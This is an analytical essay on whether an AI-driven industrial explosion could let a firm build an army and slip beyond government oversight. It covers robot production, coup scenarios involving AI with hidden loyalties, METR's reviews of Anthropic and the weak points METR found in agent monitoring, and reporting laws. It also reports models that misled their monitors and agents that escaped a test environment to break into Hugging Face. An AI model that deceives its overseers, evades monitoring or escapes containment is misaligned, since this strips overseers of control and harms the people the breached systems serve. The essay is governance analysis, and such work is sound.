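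In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Wiblin and Harris (2024) raised an objection from biology with Shulman. Bacteria can double within a day, but large and complicated animals take far longer, so a whole industrial economy might take years to double. Shulman agreed that the pattern is real, but attributed much of it to the effort of finding food. Farmers who give chickens unlimited food have bred birds that grow enormous in six weeks. Humans also spend years learning, whereas a firm can copy a trained AI system onto each new machine. This answers the objection well for training, but it doesn't show how fast a chip factory can copy itself.

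### A slower estimate from official statistics

An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical output that becomes possible once machines can make more machines without waiting for human workers. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, based an estimate on the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He applied to them a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann, which finds the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it puts everything it makes into expansion.

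He found that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Economies grow much more slowly today because extra factories would have nobody to work in them, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. If robots could do the work, reinvesting far more would be profitable. A robot that cost $30,000 and replaced labour worth $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. An economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

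The estimate assumes AI that can do any job a person can do remotely, which Binder did not think existed in August 2026. He argues that such a system could also control robots, since remote work already includes tasks that need spatial reasoning and quick reactions. He assumes no new production technology, which probably makes the estimate too slow. Growth would continue for some time even if a few tasks still needed people. If humans had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that task, and output could grow twentyfold before the economy ran short of workers.

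Binder expects a slower start, because the world has few autonomous robots and few spare machine tools. Total economic output would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought's Davidson and MacAskill consider much faster growth. They divide the industrial explosion into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce without them, and finally machines build things atom by atom. They discuss a case for output that doubles every week. Weekly doubling would be a much bolder assumption than Binder's, which relies only on machines that industry already knows how to make.

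### What a doubling time means

If a firm starts with *N*₀ robots and the number doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has

*N* = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

Going from 100,000 robots to ten million is a hundredfold increase, or about 6.6 doublings (2^6.6 ≈ 100). How long that takes depends entirely on the doubling time, *d*.

| Time to double | Basis | From 100,000 to ten million |
|---|---|---|
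| 8 years | Growth in the world's stock of industrial robots in 2025 | 53 years |
| 1 year | Binder's estimate, without construction delays | 6.6 years |
| 3 months | One reading of the "months" that Shulman described to Patel | 20 months |
| 1 week | The fastest case that Davidson and MacAskill discuss | Under 7 weeks |

Most of the robots appear near the end of the buildup. A firm a year away from having ten million robots would have only 625,000 if the number doubled every three months, but five million if it doubled every year. A government that attacked a year early would face a much smaller force in the faster case, but it would also lose far more by waiting.

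The doubling time also determines how many extra machines a short lead would give a firm. Suppose it starts building six months before a rival that grows at the same rate. If output doubles every year, the firm will have about 1.4 times as many machines as the rival. If output doubles every month, it will have 64 times as many.

### What factories make now

The world has probably not yet made 100,000 humanoid robots, the number this example starts with. Chinese manufacturers shipped 14,400 in 2025, about eight in ten of those shipped worldwide, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Manufacturers worldwide shipped more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures from the market researcher Counterpoint in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

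WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports a second research firm's count of 19,100 humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier. At that rate shipments double about every six months, twice as fast as Binder's automated economy. But people still run the factories, and any industry can grow quickly while it is tiny. The same firm expects about 60,000 shipments in 2026 and half a million in 2030, which would mean doubling about every 16 months.

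Few of these robots are used in manufacturing. In Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year, reported in *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), about a third went into entertainment, 27 percent into data collection and research, and less than 13 percent into manufacturing. The second firm put industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 percent, but "commercial" can include robots that greet visitors at theme parks. In December Counterpoint still described factory and warehouse use as at the trial stage.

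Industrial robots, such as the arms that weld cars, are far more numerous. The International Federation of Robotics counted five million in use in 2025, 9 percent more than a year before, according to its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Factories installed over 600,000 that year. The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029, according to ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026). The industry therefore doesn't expect explosive growth this decade.

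The robots are also mostly in China, which would be an obstacle for an American AI firm trying to seize power. China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, while the United States installed 38,400. Chinese companies made over 97 percent of the humanoids in the second firm's count. An American firm would have to import its first robots from a rival power or spend years building an industry that barely exists in the United States.

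### Ukraine's drones

Military drones need no hands or legs, and Ukraine has shown how quickly a country can make them in large numbers. It first publicly planned to make a million a year. TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* reports independent analysts' estimates that it made about four million in 2025 and could make five or six million in 2026. Ukrainian officials give higher numbers. The defence ministry planned to make more than seven million in 2026, according to online.ua's *Ukraine plans to produce over 7 million drones in 2026*, and President Zelensky has spoken of ten million a year, according to TechRadar's *L’Ukraine veut produire jusqu’à 20 millions de drones*.

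These figures mix plans, factory capacity and finished drones, so the analysts' estimate is probably the safest. Deliveries through the ministry's procurement agency rose almost 3.7 times in a year, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). This is much faster than the analysts' estimate of total growth, perhaps because the agency bought a larger share of what factories were already making.

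Ukraine is good evidence that a determined country can add millions of weapons a year without an industrial explosion. It is weaker evidence that a private firm could, because Ukraine's drone effort had government backing, money from dozens of allies and public support. People also fly most of the drones. Much of the total consists of small "first-person-view" attack drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera.

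Millions of Ukrainian drones have made the Russian army's attacks much smaller but have not defeated it. Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, said in ua.news' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) that assault groups once numbered in the dozens and now often consist of a few men. But Russia has kept fighting, and Ukrainian intelligence estimates that it makes more than a million drones a year itself. A firm that built millions of drones could do terrible damage, especially by surprise, and still face a long war against an army that had time to adapt.

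### A private army that looks like a manufacturer

Tom Davidson and his co-authors at Forethought accept that nobody could secretly build an army today, because it would take many people a long time and the government would notice and stop them. They think AI could change this by replacing both the people who design weapons and the people who make them.

By 2030 the largest AI company might be able to carry out 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI became as efficient as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a human-level researcher. Machines work about five times as many hours a year as people, so these copies would do the work of 5 million to 50 billion human researchers.

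The world has about 20 million full-time researchers in all fields. At the low end of this range, the company would have a quarter of the world's research workforce, which is formidable but would leave plenty of capacity elsewhere. At the upper end, which Forethought thinks more plausible, one company could do more military research in months than everyone else does in ten years.

In Forethought's scenario, the company uses its AI to automate its own staff's work, then other office work, and then physical work. It raises trillions of dollars and openly builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make a swarm of small drones and uses the drones against military and political leaders. For most of this time the company has no army, but it has industry that it can convert into one when someone challenges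 it.

A chief executive could also build weapons in secret from the start, but Forethought calls this riskier and less plausible. The open route is harder to prevent by law, because making robots is legal and an antitrust case can take years. But it depends on a near monopoly on advanced AI, which no firm has as of December 2026.

Forethought compares such a firm to Britain, whose lead in the industrial revolution helped it conquer territory around the world. But thousands of companies shared that lead, and thousands of workers operated the machines. A single owner of an automated industrial base would need to persuade far fewer people. The comparison fairly illustrates the link between industry and military strength, though Britain's rise took generations.

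### Routes that need little hardware

A firm might not have to build an army. In Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman argues that an AI system trying to take power would begin with methods that need a lot of knowledge but few machines, such as cyber attacks. He was discussing AI that acts against everybody's wishes, but a firm directing its AI would have the same reason to start there. But he adds that stealing tens of billions of dollars would not pay for a "nation-scale military", and that somebody could destroy the attacker's servers until it had physical protection.

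Hacking the army's automated weapons, or selling it systems with hidden loyalties, would work much the same way for a firm as for a plotter inside the government. How fast either method worked would depend on how far the armed forces had automated, and hardly at all on the firm's own factories. Forethought says armies don't yet have enough autonomous weapons for someone to carry out a coup by hacking them.

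Davidson told Daniel Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that a company would find it hard to control a model secretly. It would have to fool every outside tester and most of its own staff, and somebody might invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the model. Even if nobody found out, the plot might fail if another company supplied half of the army's systems.

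But small forces have carried out coups before. Forethought mentions that 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, and that ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Davidson, drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, explains that soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most of them join whichever side they expect to win. He thinks a tenth of an automated army might be enough for a coup if the rest did nothing.

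These examples apply better to generals than to companies. A general who claims the army supports him may well be telling the truth, so a doubtful officer has reason to stay in barracks. Few officers would believe the same claim from a technology executive. The firm would have to disable the rest of the army or find a politician or general to act as its public face. Davidson told Filan that it was "a lot less clear" whether exclusive access to advanced AI would be enough for a coup without loyal machines already in place. His example was a president with a few automated factories making extraordinary new weapons, and he said the scenario depended heavily on what superhuman AI could invent.

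### Materials, energy and soldiers

A firm building ten million robots would find motors, chips and hands harder to obtain than raw materials. At 90 kilograms each, the robots would weigh about as much as 600,000 cars, which the world makes in less than four days. Shulman thinks hands would probably be the scarcest part, because factories make so few of them. Binder thinks a shortage of hands would matter less, because amputees have farmed and welded with simple two-pronged hooks, and AI could make up for clumsy tools by taking more time.

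Energy would limit an automated economy more than it would limit an army. A human body runs on about 100 watts. Ten million equally efficient robots would use a gigawatt, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, and even if they needed ten times as much, ten reactors would be enough. An entire economy, however, can't keep doubling unless its power supply does too. Binder calculates that replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would slow each doubling to nearly two years. Shulman puts the upper limit at about a thousand times today's energy use, based on how much waste heat the Earth can lose to space, so growth could continue for about ten doublings.

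A firm's dependence on suppliers it doesn't own is a more serious obstacle than any of these. Shulman and Binder describe economies that make everything they need, but a company buys its steel, motors, chips and electricity from others, and the government can order any of them to stop. To be safe from an embargo, the company would need its own mines, power stations and chip plants. These would at first take years to build, because the robots meant to speed up the work would not exist yet. AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoid robots, told Global Times that building a prototype and setting up supply chains, quality control and long-term maintenance were "entirely separate challenges".

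Factories and mines are also large and can't move, so bombers can hit them. The US armed forces already have aircraft, missiles, trained soldiers and bases across the country, and a firm's machines could not defeat them during the first few doublings. To avoid an attack in that period, the firm would have to hide what its factories were for or convince officials that they were harmless.

A government could make it easier for a firm to turn automation into an army by building the robots itself. Shulman told Patel that distrust between great powers might push each of them to authorise huge automated industries and armies, for fear that the other would do so first. Being first would matter because, as Binder points out, a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. A state in such a race would buy from AI firms as fast as it could, and a firm could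 build, with official permission, most of the factories needed for an army.

### Whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons limit what even a vastly superior army can gain. A nuclear state that is losing a war can destroy its enemy's cities, even after a surprise attack, if some of its weapons survive. Submarines help ensure that some do, because they are very hard to find. AI would undermine deterrence if it let an attacker find and destroy these weapons, stop the orders to launch them, or shoot down the missiles.

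All three are conceivable. AI could search data from satellites and underwater sensors for faint traces of submarines and mobile launchers. It could find weaknesses in the computers that carry warnings and orders. An automated economy could make more interceptors than any country can afford today. Forethought suggests that a country with AI far beyond human ability might develop weapons that change the military balance at least as much as nuclear weapons did, but doesn't explain how.

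The main counterargument is that the attacker has to destroy almost everything at the first attempt. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of sinking each one, independently of the others. The chance of sinking all ten is about 60 percent, so there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the operation against the real fleet. The defender could use AI too, to hide its submarines better and repair its software.

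Better computers can't change the fact that seawater blocks light and radar within a short distance. But even before losing its deterrent, a state that feared losing it within a few years might attack first, or let its forces launch on a warning that could be false. Deterrence between states therefore looks likely to outlast the early stages of an industrial explosion, but with a growing risk of panic. It is much harder to judge what would happen after many doublings and years of automated weapons research.

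Nuclear weapons would help a government much less against a firm at home. A president could hardly drop a nuclear bomb on a factory in Texas, because it would kill the people he was trying to protect, and the firm would know this. Ordinary bombs, soldiers and power cuts would be more useful and more believable threats. Other countries' nuclear weapons might constrain the firm more. If it took over its own state, foreign governments could still destroy its data centres, and might threaten to do so before it grew stronger.

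### Winning a war and avoiding one

A firm could escape control without being able to win a war. North Korea couldn't defeat the United States, but it can make an attack too costly. The same logic would apply to a firm. Let *p* be the government's chance of winning, *V* the value it places on regaining control and *C* the damage it expects to suffer in the fight. It has reason to act only if

*p* × *V* > *C*

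Suppose *V* is 100 and the government's chance of winning, *p*, is 90 percent, so its expected gain before damage is 90. It should act if the expected damage, *C*, is 20, but not if the firm can raise it to 95. A larger army would protect the firm by lowering *p*. A threat to shut down banks and power grids would protect it by raising *C*, and so would a biological weapon, which Shulman lists among the threats that a hostile AI might make.

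A firm would need far fewer machines to raise the damage than to defeat an army, so it might reach that point years earlier. This danger depends on how much harm the firm could do and whether officials believed it would carry out its threat, so the doubling times are of little use in judging it. Officials might well doubt the threat, because the executives, their families and most of the firm's servers would be in the country it was threatening. A threat from a few people whom the police could arrest is weaker than one from a state with its own territory, but it would become stronger if the firm's machines could carry it out after the arrests.

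### What would settle the speed of a build-up

The most useful measurement would be how long a robot factory takes to build a working copy of itself, and how many hours of human labour that requires. Both figures would have to cover the motors, chips and power equipment that the factory buys from elsewhere, since a factory that only assembles bought-in parts isn't reproducing itself. If a firm's factory copied itself in under a year with hardly any human labour, Binder's estimate would look sound and Shulman's would become much more believable. If AI that could do any remote job had been in use for five years and robot makers were still expanding only as fast as they could hire workers, the people who expect decades would have the better case.

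A factory that can copy itself might still build machines that fight poorly, so their military ability needs a separate test. Armed forces could test this by pitting an automated unit against a regular one for several weeks, with nobody flying, repairing or supplying the automated unit's machines. If the automated unit was still fighting at the end, an owner of enough such machines could do without soldiers. If it broke down once the other side jammed its signals and attacked its supplies, a firm would still need thousands of willing people.

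## Whether a government would see the danger in time

An army of machines would be hard to hide in the later stages of production. But the AI that designed it might run for months in ordinary data centres, and only the firm's staff would know how capable the AI was.

### Models at work before their release

Internal deployment means using a model inside the firm that made it. It may begin long before the model is released, or continue without a release. A firm has good reasons to start early, because its staff have to test the model anyway, the model can help them build the next one, and rivals can't study it until it goes on sale.

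For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, covers a "Model 2" that was in use only inside the company in mid-July and was slightly more capable overall than its Mythos 5 model. The company finished training Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Neither model was on sale when an outside assessment described them in November.

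A government that watches only product launches can misjudge the pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's released models alone could suggest that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. When he includes the unreleased models, the rate of progress has clearly risen.

Officials would need to know what a firm's best model can do, but a test score wouldn't be enough. They would also need to know how much computing power the firm devotes to its own projects, since it can run far more copies of a model than any customer could afford. They would need to know which systems the model can reach and what it may do there without approval. They would also need to know who can give it orders or change its training, because a model that secretly serves one executive could get the same score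 as one that serves the whole company.

The firm itself may not know everything its agents have done. Staff at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, have twice spent three weeks attacking a company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. They tested Anthropic's in March 2026 and OpenAI's in October, the second time with a colleague from Redwood Research, and found new weaknesses in both. An official who asked either company for a full record of its agents' actions might have received an honest but incomplete answer.

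### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR has had an unusually good view of a frontier firm. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on interviews with about 15 people and about eleven weeks of access to internal data, including scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing, and staff surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

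Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Benchmark scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but different assumptions about how hard the tasks were gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up in October to AI, but called this estimate subjective.

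Readers can't check most of this. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to verify. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That danger is real, but it is a better reason to show officials the evidence in confidence than to keep it from everyone in government. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report.

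METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report with the private version. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it put its best estimate just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A firm's statement can therefore be accurate, since 1.97 is less than two, and still give officials the wrong impression.

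Specialists had the wrong impression too. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. They study AI progress full time, so a civil servant who relied on public sources would probably have done no better.

METR's October review of the same risk report covered a different danger, that the models might act against their makers' wishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but redacted nothing. Their best guess was that the risk in July had been low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They said the report was "far from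 adequate" to confidently rule out misalignment. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

Anthropic deserves some credit for giving access to critics who then published unwelcome conclusions. METR had already found in May that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a poorly designed staff survey. Other firms have also opened up to some extent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise early in the year in which Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic. But participation was voluntary, so a firm that meant to escape control could decline, or could invite the evaluators and leave the important project out of the files it gave them.

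### What employees told a reporter

Staff can reveal things a firm leaves out of its reports. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported the views of more than two dozen sources. They described internal models that were far stronger than the public ones and had been difficult or at times impossible to control in tests. Some of the most advanced systems had given misleading explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted training to stop.

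The companies didn't dismiss the concerns. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic acknowledged that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This matters because a government that only blocked sales would leave the model running inside the company, where officials can see it least.

Anonymous accounts have limits as a warning system. Outsiders can't tell how many of the sources had worked with the strongest models, or whether their teammates disagreed. Leaks will also become rarer if AI replaces the employees who might talk.

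### What firms have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the American law that deals most directly with companies' internal use of their own AI models. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. Companies normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people's lives are in immediate danger.

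But the law's definition of catastrophic risk would miss much of what a threatened government needs to know. It covers models that help create weapons of mass destruction, commit serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of their developer or user. A model that followed orders from the firm's chief executive to design robot factories would do none of these things, so the firm might have nothing to report until the robots attacked someone.

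A firm also writes its own framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, another essay by Mowshowitz, reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If that is right, California could enforce the framework and still learn little about how Anthropic uses its strongest models internally.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives firms only 72 hours to report an incident. Neither state stations inspectors in the companies, though some bills before Congress propose this.

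The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold for "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training uses more than a certain amount of computation. The company must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, demand documents, and evaluate a model itself. But the duties are designed for models on the European market. According to the act's preamble, they generally shouldn't apply to a model used for purely internal processes, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant ones. A firm and the Commission could therefore both cite the preamble when disagreeing about whether the duties cover an internal model.

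The official evaluators in the United States and Britain, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the AI Security Institute, mostly depend on companies' cooperation for access to unreleased models. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes CAISI's work with developers as a partnership, and urges Congress to give the centre clear legal authority and make its evaluations compulsory for the most capable models before release. Both bodies can test models that are publicly available. They published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability a week after China's Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). They could not have assessed a model whose existence the company had kept secret.

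The voluntary arrangement for the American government to see models 30 days before release also doesn't cover models that stay inside the firm, since they have no release date. OpenAI acknowledges that tests tied to a release may not show governments how capabilities are developing, and that policymakers have "limited visibility" into how far AI is improving itself.

### Agents that left their test environments

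In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had broken into another company, the AI platform Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski write that OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated, and that the models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's live systems. In August Meta reported that its own AI had attacked another company, and Anthropic has disclosed incidents too.

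None of this required a product launch. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators focus too much on the terms of model releases and too little on how firms deploy and contain models, which is where OpenAI failed.

By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

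Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over such tests. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's models did reach the real world, but that exception seems meant for planned trials, and OpenAI had planned a sealed test. If the lawyers are right, a company could use its strongest model for research for months before European officials had any right to examine it. A dangerous lead would develop during that period, and the Commission could ask about it if it won the argument.

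### Signs outside the building

Physical signs are harder to hide. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes, and the utility that supplies it knows how much it uses. Satellites can photograph the construction, chip makers keep records of their sales, and job advertisements show what kinds of engineer a firm wants. A publicly traded company also has to tell investors about its largest commitments.

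Officials can use these signs to judge how much a firm is building, but not reliably what it is for. A data centre serving customers can look the same from the air as one running thousands of agents on weapons research. Chip purchases would also have been a bad guide to Anthropic's progress in 2026. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration. An official who assumed that capability was growing in step with that computation would have expected about one year of progress when there were about two.

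Hiring may also become a misleading sign of what a firm is doing. Recruiting hundreds of robotics engineers would attract attention, but a firm whose AI could do their work might recruit hardly anyone.

Physical signs would help officials notice a robot army, but not a plan to hack military machines or sell the armed forces systems with hidden loyalties. A firm could pursue either plan on computers it already owned. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, but defenders would detect such an attack only after it had begun.

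In the earlier hypothetical, a government with a standing power to act needed ten months to stop a firm, and the firm would be out of reach eighteen months after its first suspicious order for robot parts. Suppose the firm disguises its orders as parts for delivery machines, and nobody has reason for suspicion until nine months after the first one. The government then has nine months to respond instead of eighteen, so it acts a month too late even though its officials work just as fast.

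### Seeing a capability and agreeing that it is a threat

People can accept the same facts and still disagree about the danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and said it based this on models it expected to build, not on those it already had. Google DeepMind supported Dario Amodei's September call for a slowdown, but President Trump and Jensen Huang disagreed.

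The break-in at Hugging Face led to a similar argument. Many news reports said the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski disagree, because the models were doing what people had told them to do and no one had reliably enforced limits on them. Calvin says that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming its own incidents on misconfiguration, and later retreated from that explanation. A legislator who believes the models went rogue will want new controls on what firms may train, while one who believes they followed instructions without enforced limits may settle for more secure test environments.

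Hesitation can be reasonable because most warning signs have harmless explanations. Suppose one firm in fifty is secretly building a military force, and a suspicious pattern of orders appears at 90 percent of such firms and 10 percent of innocent ones. Among 1,000 firms, 18 of the 20 dangerous ones would show the pattern, but so would 98 of the 980 innocent ones. A firm with the pattern would therefore have an 18 in 116 chance of being dangerous, or about 16 percent. That justifies an inspection, but an official who shut down firms on that evidence alone would be wrong about five times out of six.

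The official therefore needs a way to find out more, and evidence that other people can examine. Secrecy makes that evidence harder to provide. If a firm shows its internal data only to a few cleared officials, they may be convinced but unable to explain to Congress or a judge why they want to act. The Axios report was public, but nobody could check its claims. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Representative Greg Casar responded that the public should hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the following year to act.

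### How to test whether officials can see

The public record doesn't show how much governments already know. Firms may brief intelligence agencies privately, and the agencies may have their own sources. METR's experience is good evidence of what a friendly outsider could learn and publish in 2026, but weaker evidence of what a president could find out.

A blind test would measure how well a government keeps track of the firms. Government analysts would write down, without special help from the firms, what they believed each firm's best internal model could do, when staff had started using it and how much computing power the firm was using for its own research. Auditors with full access would then compare the answers with the firms' records. If the analysts were only a few weeks behind at every firm, that would strongly support the view that the state would notice a rival. If they missed whole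 models, or learned of them only from the press, the case that governments will be outpaced would be much stronger.

The test would have to be repeated, because a delay that is tolerable now may later be too long. METR published its findings twelve weeks after its access began. At the doubled pace METR described, Anthropic would have made about as much progress in those twelve weeks as it used to make in twenty-four weeks.

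## How long democratic governments take to act

Officials who notice a danger in time still have to agree on a response and carry it out. Critics of American government say both steps now take far too long. If they are right, the slowness should show up in measures of state capacity and in the time it takes to pass a law, write a rule or buy a weapon.

### Whether state capacity has declined

The World Bank's government effectiveness index is the best-known measure. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains that the index combines existing surveys of households and businesses with experts' ratings, and gives most weight to the sources that seem to contain the least error. The World Bank's list of questions (2025) covers the quality of the bureaucracy, but also roads, trains, primary schools and whether businesses find tax offices an obstacle. The index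 therefore measures how well people think a government serves them, rather than what that government could make a reluctant company do.

The World Bank's score for the effectiveness of the US government fell from 1.74 in 2004 to 1.45 in 2019 and 1.22 in 2023, on a scale from about −2.5 to 2.5, according to HistorySaid's *United States Government Effectiveness*. However, until 2025 the bank set the world average at zero in every year, so a country's score could drop because others had improved. Jiang and colleagues removed that constraint and found that about 65 percent of economies scored higher in 2024 than in 2004, while only about one in 200 had declined by more than the margin of error. Unless the United States was among those few, its decline was within the bank's margin of error.

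In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, Hanson and Sigman (2021) tried to measure what a state is able to do, building on Michael Mann's idea of infrastructural power. They used 21 indicators, including tax revenue, military spending, police numbers and how often a country holds a census. They distinguished the abilities to tax, coerce and administer, but expected each to support the others. With their statistical model, they could reliably identify only one underlying quantity, so they gave each country a single score.

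Hanson and Sigman also avoided judging states by results such as school enrolment, because a government may be able to do something and choose not to. This matters for the argument about vetoes. A country with excellent engineers and a deadlocked legislature would have poor trains, and the World Bank would give it a lower score as a result, while Hanson and Sigman might still score it highly. Their data can't settle whether American capacity has declined recently, because they end in 2015, and as of July 2026 Our World in Data's *State Capacity Index* (2023) had nothing later.

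Other sources disagree. Knudsen (2023), in *A falling star?*, reported that another index, the Berggruen Governance Index, showed American state capacity declining for years while the provision of public goods held steady. Noah Smith argued in Noahpinion's *U.S. state capacity is actually pretty high* that the United States developed and made highly effective Covid vaccines and at first gave them out faster than almost any other country. It fell behind later, he wrote, because many people refused them, not because of dose shortages or logistical failures.

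The evidence for some decline is fairly good, but none of these indexes measures how long a government takes to make decisions, and a highly capable state could still act too late.

### Fewer people and more procedures

The political scientist David Lewis thinks the decline in the American government's capacity is real and began long before the current administration. In *State Capacity and American Power*, Lewis (2026) calculates that federal spending rose from $733 billion in 1960 to $5.5 trillion in 2025, adjusted for inflation, while the civilian workforce grew by only 26 percent. Part of this gap doesn't reflect decline, because sending a pension cheque takes less work than inspecting a factory. But the government also handed much of its work to contractors, states and grant recipients. In Lewis's account, it became good at making policy, buying and managing, but poor at doing things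 directly. Inspecting an AI firm's data centres would require the kind of direct work it does poorly.

The federal government then lost staff quickly. The Government Accountability Office's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) found that 22 large agencies lost nearly 256,000 employees between December 2024 and January 2026, more than 11 percent of the total. The cuts were very uneven, with Homeland Security losing about 1 percent of its staff and the Department of Education more than 45 percent. The Office of Personnel Management's *Workforce Changes* (2026) put the net loss since President Trump's inauguration at about 258,000 as of September 2026, although some military figures were missing. Most of the loss therefore seems to have happened in 2025.

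Lewis says that policymaking capacity changed only slowly up to 2024 and grew in some places, including the Department of Defense. A government could lose a tenth of its staff and still keep most of the people who would deal with a dangerous company, but it could not quickly replace the people it lost. Lewis expects that new procedures would take a few months to a few years to restore, but that the full benefits of rebuilding the workforce might not arrive for ten to fifteen years.

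More staff would not help much if procedures kept them from acting. Jennifer Pahlka, who founded the civic technology group Code for America, argued this in her 2023 book *Recoding America*. In 2020 she helped lead a task force on California's backlog of unemployment claims. One claims processor, who had been in the job for 17 years, kept telling her colleagues that he was the new guy and couldn't answer their questions, because the rules were so complicated that he was still learning them.

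Pahlka argues that instructions become more rigid as they pass down through government. Lawmakers write a broad goal, a department turns it into guidance, and a contractor several levels below treats the guidance as a strict requirement, even when it makes the product worse. Lawmakers often respond to the resulting failure by adding rules. None of this involves a veto, so a president could win every vote in Congress and still wait years for the result.

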